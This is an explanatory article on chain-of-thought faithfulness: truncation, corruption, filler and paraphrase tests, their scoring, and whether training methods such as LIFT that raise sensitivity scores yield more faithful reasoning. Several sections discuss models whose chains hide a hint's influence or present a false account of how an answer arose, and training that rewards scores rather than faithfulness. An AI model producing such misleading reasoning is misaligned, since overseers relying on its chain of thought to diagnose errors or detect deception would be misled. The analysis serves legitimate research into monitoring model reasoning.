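# Why higher intervention sensitivity after training may not mean more faithful reasoning

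## How truncation, corruption and early-answering tests work

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its answer. It can include facts, sums and comparisons of the options, usually in ordinary sentences. Models answer many multi-step questions more accurately when they write one first. People also read chains of thought as explanations. They can check the steps for errors when deciding whether to rely on an answer, and safety researchers hope to catch bad behaviour in the same way. Both uses assume that the chain is faithful, meaning that it correctly represents what produced the answer.

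The model writes the chain of thought before the answer, but the answer may not depend on the chain. The question is still in the model's input when it answers, and may be enough on its own to determine the answer. Researchers call the chain post hoc if the answer was already determined before the model wrote the chain, so that deleting the chain would not change the answer.

Researchers edit a model's chain of thought and check whether its answer changes. The model's intervention sensitivity is how much or how often the answer changes. Several groups have trained models to score higher on such tests and have reported more faithful reasoning as a result. Whether higher scores show more faithful reasoning depends on what the tests measure, which depends on procedural details that are easy to overlook.

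### Four ways to edit a chain

The tests in use today come largely from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic. They used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and sampled 100 chains of thought for every question in eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They split each chain into sentences and treated each sentence as a step, which gave an average of four steps per chain. After each chain, they used a fixed prompt to ask the model for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability it gave to each option.

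One of their questions shows how the edits work. In an invented population, 30% of people own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have four or more. The model has to find what percentage of the whole population has four or more. In its chain of thought, it restates the 30%, then the 24%, multiplies them to get 7.2%, and names choice D.

**Truncation**, or early answering, is the simplest edit. The researchers cut the chain before the first sentence, then after each sentence in turn, and make the model answer from what is left. If the model already picks D after the first sentence, the later multiplication made no difference to the answer. A model that relies on its reasoning should often give a different answer when the cut comes early, and reach its final answer only when enough of the chain remains.

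In the **corruption** test, which Lanham and colleagues call adding mistakes, a second model rewrites one sentence of the chain so that it contains an error. The original model then continues the chain from the error and answers. In the TV example, the altered sentence put the share of owners with four or more sets at 20%. The model computed 20% of 30%, got 6%, and picked choice C, 4.67%. The answer changed, as one would expect if the chain matters. None of the options was 6%, and Lanham and colleagues describe the model as choosing the nearest one, but 7.2% is slightly nearer than 4.67%. If the model had picked 7.2%, the test would have recorded no change even though the model had followed the error. Lanham and colleagues also estimate that their procedure produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so some of the remaining cases may have contained no real mistake to follow.

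The **filler** test replaces the whole chain with strings of dots. A longer input gives the model more computation before it has to answer, and in the 2023 version, Lanham and colleagues were concerned that the model might use this for reasoning it never writes down. If so, dots should also improve accuracy. The researchers tried lengths from zero up to the longest chain sampled for the question. Accuracy did not improve, and it fell slightly on a couple of benchmarks.

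Later researchers mostly score this test differently. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), replace the chain with a single "..." and score the chain 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it does not. The two versions can give opposite results. If a model answers an easy question correctly with or without a chain, it passes the 2023 test because dots add nothing to its accuracy, but it fails the later one because its answer stays the same when dots replace the chain.

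In the **paraphrase** test, unlike the others, the answer is expected to stay the same. A model might hide information in its wording or punctuation that a human reader would miss, and rewording would destroy that information. Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, then let the original model write the rest. They didn't reword whole chains because the last steps almost always state the answer, which a paraphrase would preserve. Accuracy after paraphrasing stayed close to the original on almost all tasks.

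### The area over the curve

Truncation yields one number per cut, and Lanham and colleagues condense these into a single score. For each cut they compute how often the model's answer matches the one it gave after the full chain. Take chains of four steps, and say the answers match in 40, 50, 70, 90 and 100% of cases after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps. Plot these points against the fraction of the chain that the model has seen, from 0 to 1, and join them with straight lines. Each step covers a quarter of the width, and the average height over each step is the mean of its two end points:

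area under the curve = 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.95) = 0.70

area over the curve = 1 − 0.70 = 0.30

A larger area over the curve means the model needed more of its chain to reach its final answer. Chains of different lengths give different curves, so Lanham and colleagues compute an area for each length and weight it by the share of samples with that length. If 60% of a benchmark's chains have four steps and an area of 0.30, and the other 40% have three steps and an area of 0.20, the weighted area for the benchmark is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.26.

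The area is an average, so curves with different shapes can have the same area. A match rate that stays at about 66% until the last step and then jumps to 100% also leaves an area of 0.30 above it, though a single sentence accounts for the entire effect. The usable range is also narrower than 0 to 1. A model that guessed at random among five options until it saw the last of four steps would have a match rate of about 20% before that step, which gives an area of 0.70.

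Lanham and colleagues computed the same kind of score for the corruption test, using the position of the mistake instead of the position of the cut. Their results for both, with the model's accuracy in per cent:

| Benchmark | Area over curve, truncation | Area over curve, corruption | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
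| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

Writing the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the three science benchmarks with the lowest rates. Sensitivity also doesn't closely match how much the chain improves accuracy. On LogiQA, the chain often changed the answer but left accuracy about the same, so it must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

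Corruption also scores higher than truncation in every row. One likely reason is that a wrong step can lead the model away from an answer it could have reached with no chain. Another is that the model writes a fresh continuation after the mistake, and two chains sampled for the same question do not always end in the same answer, even without corruption. Lanham and colleagues plot a baseline for this kind of chance variation in the paraphrase test, but they do not subtract one from their corruption scores.

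Lanham and colleagues then ran a simpler variant across a range of model sizes, comparing only the answer with no chain and the answer with the full one. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, whose difficulty they could set, sensitivity fell as models grew and as the sums got easier. They concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks, and suspected that larger models can often answer confidently without the chain. If that is right, the score partly reflects how hard the question is for the model.

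They did not treat a high score as proof of faithfulness. They wrote that "Reasoning not being post-hoc does not guarantee faithfulness", and that post hoc reasoning may still be faithful. They argued only that a chain that influences the answer has fewer remaining ways to be unfaithful. They designed each test to rule out one kind of failure, and had no independent view of the model's internal process to check the tests against. An answer can depend on a chain that leaves out something important, which is why later writers separate necessity from sufficiency and completeness.

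### Graded scores, and what follows the edit

Counting changed answers is a blunt measure. If an edit lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still gives that answer and the count stays at zero. Many researchers now use a graded score instead. Write q for the question, c for the original chain, c′ for the edited chain and a for the answer that the model gave after c. The log-probability drop is

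log p(a | q, c) − log p(a | q, c′)

A drop of zero means the edit made no difference. With natural logarithms, a drop of s means the original answer has become e^s times less likely, so the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 scores about 0.41 and a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 scores about 1.10. *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses this score both to train models and to evaluate them. Other papers use the difference between the probabilities themselves. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) takes the absolute value of this difference, so an edit that makes the original answer more likely also counts as sensitivity.

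How the test handles the steps after the edit matters at least as much. Lanham and colleagues have the model regenerate them. The alternative is to leave them unchanged. In the TV example, the chain would then put the share at 20%, still multiply 24% by 30%, and name choice D. A model that answers D here may have ignored the chain, or it may have read the later steps, which still contain the correct calculation. Regenerating the later steps rules out the second explanation, but the model may then notice the mistake and correct it, in which case the answer stays the same even though the model read the altered step closely.

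*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates two questions. The first is whether the model needs its chain of thought, which truncation addresses. The second is whether a wrong chain constrains what the model writes next, and testing that requires inserting an error and letting the model continue.

Swaroop and colleagues measured all three variants on the same models, replacing a step with an irrelevant fact where Lanham and colleagues would have inserted a mistake. Before any training for faithfulness, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned only on final answers had an average log-probability drop on the maths benchmark GSM8K of 1.16 when it rewrote the later steps, 1.10 when they stayed fixed, and 3.95 under truncation. They expect rewriting the later steps to give a higher score than keeping them, because the model is free to depart from its original reasoning after the edit. Rewriting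 scored higher in seven of their nine pairings of model and benchmark. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, the same Mistral model scored lower with rewritten steps (1.04) than with kept ones (2.05). A corruption score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the later steps were rewritten or kept.

The tests are still in use, several model generations after 2023. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, calls corruption studies the standard tool for evaluating whether chains of thought are faithful. He corrupts the first, middle or last third of a finished chain, keeps the later steps, and measures the loss of accuracy. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, apply all four tests to recent small open models, with some shortcuts. They truncate once, removing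 a third of the chain, whereas Lanham and colleagues cut after every sentence. To add a mistake, they have a helper model swap one word for its opposite. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) includes only chains that ended in a correct answer, while Lanham and colleagues compare each answer with the model's own earlier one. Truncation or corruption scores from two papers can therefore measure rather different things.

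### An early case of a higher score

Alongside the 2023 tests, an overlapping group at Anthropic published a way to raise the scores. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model break each question into subquestions. To answer whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, the model would first write subquestions about when each band formed. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes all the subquestions and their answers in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question, and then uses the collected answers to give a final one.

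They compared both with ordinary chains of thought on 1,200 questions from four benchmarks. Their truncation score is again an area over the curve, computed with the straight-line rule from the example above but expressed in percentage points. The corruption score is the percentage of final answers that changed after a mistake was inserted and the later steps were regenerated.

| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
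|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Truncation sensitivity | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Corruption sensitivity (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy change in a biased context (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The last row comes from a different kind of test, in which the researchers added a bias to the prompt, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and measured how far accuracy fell. The reasoning samples they inspected did not mention the bias, so a large drop suggests that the bias influenced the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

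Factored decomposition did best on all three measures of faithfulness but lost about four points of accuracy. Evidence beyond the sensitivity tests therefore supported the claim that its reasoning was more faithful. The results for chain-of-thought decomposition were mixed. Its corruption sensitivity was three times that of ordinary chains of thought, but its truncation sensitivity was almost the same, and the planted bias hurt its performance more. Radhakrishnan and colleagues made no claim about which measure matters most. They put the scores on a common scale, averaged them, and on that basis judged its reasoning more faithful than an ordinary chain of thought. A reader who cared mainly about undisclosed influences would have judged the ordinary chain of thought more faithful.

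They changed the prompts but not the model's weights, so the same network read all three kinds of reasoning. The differences in sensitivity therefore came from the text and the prompt around it. Training changes both how the model writes a chain of reasoning and how it turns a given question and chain into an answer. Either change can raise the score, so a higher score after training may not come from differences in the text.

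## What "faithful" adds to "the answer depends on the reasoning"

Suppose a research group trains a model, finds that edits to its chains of thought now change more of its answers, and concludes that its reasoning has become more faithful. That conclusion rests on several premises, some of which usually go unstated:

1. The score rose after training.
2. The test measured the same thing before and after training.
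3. So the answer depends more on the chain of thought than it did before.
4. The answer depends on what the steps say, and not on surface tokens: words, numbers or format marks that the model reacts to regardless of the argument around them.
5. The chain of thought omits nothing that mattered to the answer.

So the reasoning is more faithful.

The experiment bears only on the first three. The last two need other evidence, but they don't have to hold perfectly. Because the conclusion compares the model before and after training, it is enough if training has made neither of them worse.

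Any of the five can be false. A rise in the score may be due to chance. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, ran a set of such tests three times on the same 100 examples with seven models. The scores varied considerably between runs because the models wrote different explanations each time, so a small gain between single runs before and after training may not be an effect of the training.

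Training may also have changed what the test measures. If the model loses the ability to answer without reasoning, it has to guess when its chain is truncated, so the truncation score rises even though the model uses a finished chain exactly as it did before. Even when the test is stable, the gain may hold for only one kind of edit, as it largely did for chain-of-thought decomposition, and the third premise is then a poor summary of the result.

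The fourth premise fails if the model has learnt to repeat whatever number follows "The answer is". Editing that number then changes the model's answer, even if the model ignores every earlier step. The fifth premise fails if a user's suggestion leads the model to write a slanted argument, which it then follows without mentioning the suggestion.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) formalizes some of these ideas, using P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. Reasoning is faithful when the information in P that bears on A reaches A through C, and unfaithful when some of that information goes directly from P to A.

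Their definitions use two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the chain. It is 0 bits if the chain settles the answer and 2 bits if four options remain equally likely. The conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is the amount by which the prompt would reduce that remaining uncertainty:

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

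A faithful chain must then have three properties:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so the chain contains enough to determine the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero, so the prompt adds nothing about the answer that the chain does not already contain.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so altering the chain changes the answer.

The first two describe how prompts, chains and answers vary together. Necessity describes what would happen if someone changed the chain, so establishing it requires an experiment, such as a truncation, corruption or filler test.

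Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent, and examples support this for almost every pair. If a model settles on an answer from the prompt and then writes a chain that ends by stating it, the chain is sufficient and complete. It is not necessary, because the model would give the same answer after any edit. If a model instead picks an option at random regardless of what it has read, its chain is neither sufficient nor necessary. The chain is trivially complete, since the prompt adds no information about a random choice. In a third case, a chain rules out two of four options, and a hint in the prompt then decides between the remaining two, pointing to each equally often. The chain is necessary, because ruling out other options would have led to another answer. But H(A | C) is 1 bit and H(A | P, C) is 0, so I(P; A | C) is also 1 bit, and the chain is neither sufficient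 nor complete.

A perfectly sufficient chain is still complete. Entropy cannot be negative, so by the formula above, I(P; A | C) can never exceed H(A | C). If the chain leaves no uncertainty about the answer, the prompt can add no information about it. A chain can score as sufficient without being complete only because Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency with a different model from the one they are testing. They give the chain to an outside reference model and compute the entropy of its answers, to find out whether the chain is informative to an external observer. The reference model may be certain that a chain leads to 30 while the tested model, influenced by a hint, answers 32. The measured entropy is then low even though the prompt still directly influences the answer.

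It is also hard to design a necessity score that tracks faithfulness. Jia and colleagues compared two open models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, on difficult science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four language models used as judges, Qwen's chains acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek's 54.3%. One of the study's necessity scores measures how far the answer probabilities shift when the model can no longer attend to its chain, much like a graded filler test. DeepSeek scored higher on this measure, although it disclosed the hint's influence less often. One possible reason is that a model that openly adopts a hint can still find the same answer in the prompt when it can't attend to its chain. The comparison shows that a higher necessity score can go with less disclosure, but it can't establish a general rule, because it covers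 only two models and judges faithfulness by whether the chain mentions the hint.

None of the three properties corresponds to the fourth premise, that the answer depends on what the steps say. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, try to measure this. For each step, and for the final answer, they identify its support: a smallest set of earlier steps from which, together with the question, one could derive it. With q for the question, S for the support of the answer and R for the rest of the steps, the information that the chain provides about the answer splits into two parts:

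I(A; C | q) = I(A; S | q) + I(A; R | q, S)

The first part is the dependence we would expect from the meaning of the steps. The second is dependence on steps that, on a plain reading, should no longer matter. Liu and colleagues add up both parts over every step of the chain and treat the second part's share of the total as the degree of unfaithfulness. But if a chain ends by stating the answer, the answer follows from that line alone. A model that only copies the line would look faithful in this last step, and any sign of unfaithfulness would have to come from how it wrote the earlier steps.

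### Four imagined models

An example from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, makes these distinctions easier to see. The question is the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A good chain computes the hypotenuse, 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Imagine four models that all write fluent chains for questions like this one:

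| Imagined model | Truncation sensitivity | Corruption sensitivity | Answer after paraphrase | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its chain | Low | Low | Same | No, unless the chain happens to match the hidden computation |
| Copies the last number in its chain | High | High if the edit leads to a different last number | Same, if the last number stays last | No, unless the steps produced that number |
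| Follows a chain that hides a hint | High | High | Same | No |
| Reasons through the steps and repairs inserted errors | High | Low | Same | Yes |

The tests were designed to detect the model that ignores its chain, and they do. This model works out 30 cm from the question before it writes anything. Its chain could still describe that hidden work accurately, but the tests would not show it.

The copying model answers 13 if the chain stops at the hypotenuse and 30 if it runs to the end, so truncation repeatedly changes its answer. Its corruption score depends on the procedure. If the tester inserts a hypotenuse of 16 and lets the model continue, the model may write a total of 33 and copy that. If the tester keeps the later steps, the last number is still 30 and the score is zero. The chain may still be faithful if the earlier steps produced the total while the model was writing, since a person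 who has finished a sum also just reads off the last line. But truncation shows only that the model needs the last number when it answers, whether or not the earlier steps produced that number.

Barez and colleagues provide a hint for the hint-hiding model, the prompt line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model computes the hypotenuse correctly, writes that the sides add up to 32, and answers 32, without mentioning the hint. Suppose it uses the hint only while writing the chain, then answers from the chain alone. It then needs its chain and follows errors in it, so it scores high on both tests. It also has all three formal properties: the chain determines the answer because it states 32, the prompt adds nothing once one has the chain, and altering the chain changes the answer.

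Formal completeness is therefore weaker than the fifth premise. Jia and colleagues use a hidden hint as their main example of an incomplete chain, but in their example the hint changes the answer and leaves the chain almost the same. Here the hint also changes the chain, and all the information reaches the answer through the text, but a reader cannot tell from the text where the 32 came from.

Some researchers would not call this unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints can act through chains that never mention them, and they argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such omissions may only make a chain incomplete. A transformer's computation is spread over many components, so any account of it in ordinary sentences has to leave things out. This is a good defence of a chain that skips a detail, but it is weaker here because the chain presents 32 as the result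 of an addition, which is a false account of its origin. Barez and colleagues call chains of this kind "actively misleading".

The corruption test can also err in the opposite direction, as it does with the repairing model. When a tester inserts a hypotenuse of 16, the model recomputes 13 and answers 30, so the test records no change. If the model writes down its correction, nothing is wrong with its reasoning. Barez and colleagues object to silent correction, where a chain gives 16 and later uses 13 without explaining the change, because the answer then comes partly from computation that the chain leaves out. But this fault is in the edited chain. It shows that the model can recover from a wrong step, but not whether the model relies on that step when it is right.

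All four models pass the paraphrase test, so it cannot distinguish them. A full rewording could make the copying model fail by changing the order of the numbers ("30 cm is the sum of 5, 12 and 13"), but Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginning of each chain.

Suppose training turns a model that ignored its chain into one that copies the last number. Its truncation score rises from low to high, but the chain may be no better as an explanation. If training instead turns a copying model into a repairing one, its corruption score falls even though its reasoning has become more faithful. Whether a score rises or falls is therefore a poor guide to faithfulness unless we know from other evidence which kind of model training started from and which kind it produced.

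### Do the tests measure faithfulness at all?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests of this sort measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Self-consistency means that a model's answers fit with one another and with its explanations. The tests only edit the model's input and compare its outputs, without examining the process in between. A model could in principle produce consistent outputs while one part of the network generated the answers and an unrelated part generated the explanations. They therefore consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

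They add that a favourable result is always provisional, because the tester may not have found the edit that would expose an inconsistency. They compare this to a police officer who questions a suspect for hours, waiting for the story to break down. Researchers also cannot check the tests against correct labels, because nobody knows which explanations are faithful.

To support the argument, they ran existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-2-7B counted as faithful in 1% to 65% of cases, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 0% on truncation, filler and corruption, and 100% on paraphrase and on a test in which the answer should not follow a planted suggestion. GPT-2 hardly reacted to any edit, so it passed the tests in which the answer should stay the same and failed the rest.

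These disagreements are weaker evidence than they look. The tests reward different behaviour by design. On this task, those of the 11 models that score higher on truncation tend to score lower on paraphrase, which would be expected if both scores partly reflect how easily a model's answer changes. Tests that measured different aspects of faithfulness could disagree just as widely.

The main argument also applies less fully to chains of thought than to explanations that a model writes after answering. A chain is part of the input from which the model produces its answer, so editing it changes a real stage of the process, and a changed answer shows that this stage had an effect. The experiment doesn't show how the model used the text or what shaped it, which are the subjects of the fourth and fifth premises. The claim that faithfulness requires self-consistency also needs care, because a faithful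 model that repairs errors can fail the corruption test. Faithfulness requires the right kind of consistency, and no single edit can test for it.

Other researchers accept that self-consistency is what one can measure, and want to train for it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures of language models show up only when one compares answers to related inputs. For example, a model that agrees with each user's opinion may look reasonable in each conversation. They propose adding to the usual training objective a function that scores 0 when a set of responses is consistent and −1 when it is not. They treat a faithful chain of thought as a special case of consistency. To test for it, one changes the factors in the prompt that the chain describes as decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the chain implies.

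This is a more demanding test than truncation because it depends on the content of the chain. It could catch the hint-hiding model. If the legs become 9 cm and 12 cm, the method in the chain implies a perimeter of 36 cm, and a model that still answers 32 is not using the method it described. The copying model would probably pass, since it would write a new chain ending in 36 and copy that answer. Even so, people could predict the copying model's behaviour from its chains, which Pres and colleagues value for its own sake. They argue that a model that can explain its behaviour consistently would be easier to audit, and might be worth some loss of accuracy.

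They also concede that a model may satisfy a consistency measure in useless ways, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They would therefore combine consistency training with ordinary helpfulness training, or limit how far the model can drift from its starting point. Neither remedy fully answers Parcalabescu and Frank, because training that rewards consistent outputs rewards every internal process that produces them, including processes that the chain does not describe. Self-consistency may well be worth having, but training for it makes a higher score on the same test weaker evidence of anything else.

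### When "faithful" just means "dependent"

Some authors count dependence as faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava, for example, call any chain faithful if it passes their version of the filler test, though they use this as one of several measures and say that no single one fully captures faithfulness. If a group uses that definition alone and trains a model to depend on its chain, the claim that the model's reasoning became more faithful is true by definition. The claim then requires only the first three premises, and it also applies to the copying and hint-hiding models.

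*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) relies heavily on this kind of dependence. It measures step necessity, which is how often removing a single step changes the answer. The reported values range from 0.1% for GPT-5.4 on classifying the sentiment of short texts to 91% for DeepSeek-R1 on school maths problems. However, a low value may come from redundancy. If a chain includes two independent calculations of the perimeter, removing any one step leaves the answer unchanged, but the chain may still describe exactly how the model reached its answer.

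The paper tries to rule this out with a bound. If a model has k independent routes to the answer, removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of them, so necessity should be at most 1/k. The paper infers that a necessity of 0.1% would take at least 1,000 separate routes, which is implausible for such a simple task. But under this bound, a necessity of 0.1% implies that k is at most 1,000, and two routes would be enough to protect the answer from the loss of any single step. The score may still be low because the model ignores its chain, but the bound does not show this.

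The choice of definition can change which explanation counts as more faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show this for explanations that pick out the important words or features of an input, not for chains of thought. One common measure keeps only the selected words and checks whether the model still makes its prediction. Another deletes those words and checks how far the prediction weakens. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that "faithful" is an incompletely specified requirement, and that anyone who measures it has to justify the chosen version by how the explanation will be used.

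Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, posted between April 2024 and June 2025. By its count, 18.6% relied on the chain as an account of the model's internal computation, for example to diagnose errors, and another 3.1% relied on it for safety purposes such as human oversight or detecting deception. People who use chains in these ways need to know that the stated steps produced the answer and that nothing important is missing, but a chain can meet a definition based on dependence without meeting either requirement.

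## Training methods that raise the scores, and what they teach

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a formula that specifies which text the model should become more likely to write in a given context. Each loss below rewards a behaviour that its designers expect to go with faithfulness, not faithfulness itself. Readers can work out what that behaviour is from the training examples.

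Some of these losses train the model to write chains, and others train it as a reader, which takes a question and a chain and produces an answer.

### Imitating sensitive chains

An obvious approach is to train the model on chains with high scores. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-Turbo in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They calculated a truncation score for each chain from the probability of the final answer at each cut. In their most selective version, they sampled ten chains per question, kept the most sensitive one, and trained only on the highest-scoring examples.

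The scores barely moved. Llama's stayed at 0.61 on the algebra benchmark AQuA and rose from 0.41 to 0.44 on LogiQA and from 0.23 to 0.27 on TruthfulQA. The largest rise was GPT-3.5's on LogiQA, from 0.40 to 0.51, but training it on its own chains without selection already gave 0.49.

As a control, Ley and colleagues also trained Llama on questions and correct answers without reasoning. Its LogiQA score rose from 0.41 to 0.65, well above the result for any set of reasoning chains. Those examples can't have taught the model to use its reasoning. The researchers don't explain the increase, and the same training slightly lowered GPT-3.5's score on LogiQA.

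Selection probably failed partly because a sensitive chain can read just like an insensitive one. A chain's score also depends on the reader and on how hard the question is, so copying the text doesn't directly train the model's response to an edit. More recent methods do train that response.

### LIFT: training on disrupted chains

LIFT, the method of Swaroop and colleagues, works in five steps:

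1. The model answers a training question with a chain of thought.
2. For each step, the researchers look up a foreign fact in a corpus of about 350,000 Wikidata facts and simple sums. They take the cluster of facts closest to the step, then the fact within it that is least like the step. The model rewrites this fact in the style of the original step.
3. The model continues the chain from the foreign fact.
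4. The researchers compute the log-probability drop of the original answer. They keep the new chain if the drop lies between 0.5 and 8, which makes the original answer between 1.6 and about 3,000 times less likely.
5. They fine-tune the model on the text after the foreign fact, giving more weight to chains with larger drops. If the weight exceeds a threshold, they also append the correct answer and train on that.

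A further term in the loss keeps the model close to its starting point.

In the earlier example of the right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, the intervention might replace the step that computes the hypotenuse with "105 + 106 equals 211". The model might then say that the three sides add up to 228 cm. That makes the correct answer, 30 cm, much less likely, so the chain enters the training set, and the loss rewards the model for writing "228 cm" after the irrelevant sum. The model might instead identify the sum as irrelevant, recompute the hypotenuse as 13 cm, and reach 30 cm. The probability of the correct answer then barely drops, so the filter discards the chain.

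The filter therefore removes good repairs along with chains that ignored the edit. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that chains below 0.5 typically ignore the altered step or correct themselves. For the two Qwen models, they also raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to 1.6 for the continuation, partly to make the model less likely to return to the original answer. Some continuations may therefore have gone wrong because of the temperature, with or without a foreign fact, and the procedure has no control for this.

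Their evaluation uses the same corpus and the same kind of edit, again followed by a fresh continuation. This table compares LIFT with a baseline fine-tuned on final answers only:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Drop, later steps rewritten | Drop, later steps kept | Drop, truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 0.50 → 0.41 | 1.16 → 1.71 | 1.10 → 1.63 | 3.95 → 5.32 |
| Mistral-7B, SVAMP | 0.70 → 0.69 | 1.04 → 2.01 | 2.05 → 2.82 | 2.91 → 4.55 |
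| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.77 → 0.84 | 0.07 → 0.72 | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.21 → 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.58 → 1.33 | 0.43 → 0.75 | 3.47 → 4.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, SVAMP | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.54 → 0.98 | 0.36 → 0.89 | 1.93 → 3.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.87 → 0.91 | 0.09 → 0.45 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.15 → 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.59 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.71 | 2.54 → 3.87 |
| Qwen3-4B, SVAMP | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.47 → 0.91 | 0.37 → 0.83 | 1.54 → 3.16 |
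| Qwen3-4B, StrategyQA | 0.87 → 0.86 | 0.03 → 0.58 | 0.05 → 0.12 | 0.15 → 0.48 |

All 27 sensitivity scores rise. Swaroop and colleagues report the largest percentage increase, 1,722%, on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that need several facts. The percentage is so large because the baseline was close to zero. After training, an average edit makes Qwen3-4B's original answer about 1.8 times less likely, which would often leave a confident answer unchanged.

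They also report no significant change in accuracy, which is about right for the Qwen models but not for Mistral-7B. Its accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.41 on GSM8K and rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on StrategyQA, and the reported intervals don't overlap in either case. With 480 questions per benchmark, each difference is nearly three standard errors.

Swaroop and colleagues don't give scores for the models before training, so part of each gap may come from how answer-only training changed the baseline. Ley and colleagues' LogiQA result suggests this effect can be large, and its direction may differ between models.

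### Reasoning from steps, or being thrown by foreign ones

The higher scores may mean that the model now draws its answer from its steps, so that a bad step leads to a bad answer. Or the model may have learnt to write a chain that goes off course after an out-of-place sentence. The loss rewards the second behaviour directly, and rewards the first only if the two occur together.

In one example from Swaroop and colleagues, the model must judge whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, an energetic dance genre, at a funeral. The question already states that funerals are sombre and don't usually involve dancing. The untrained Qwen3-4B writes a sensible four-step chain, but replacing any step doesn't change the probability of its answer. The LIFT version writes nearly the same argument in three steps, which score 2.98, 3.06 and 3.02.

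Swaroop and colleagues interpret the near-identical scores as a sign that the steps build on one another, but the scores look more like a general reaction to an out-of-place sentence. The first two steps are premises and the third is the conclusion, so one might expect them to matter by different amounts. It's also hard to see why a good reasoner should find its answer about 20 times less likely because of one irrelevant fact, when the question supplies all the premises. A single example can't settle the matter, but Swaroop and colleagues chose this one to show what LIFT does.

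The appended answers complicate things further. In the triangle example, the training text would now run from the irrelevant sum to "228 cm" and then to "Answer: 30". To predict 30 there, the model has to disregard what the chain has just concluded and work from the question or from earlier steps. This part of the loss rewards the very behaviour that LIFT is meant to remove, and it applies to the most disrupted chains. (In some cases the original answer was wrong and the disrupted chain happens to lead to the right one, but these are presumably rare for models that are mostly correct.)

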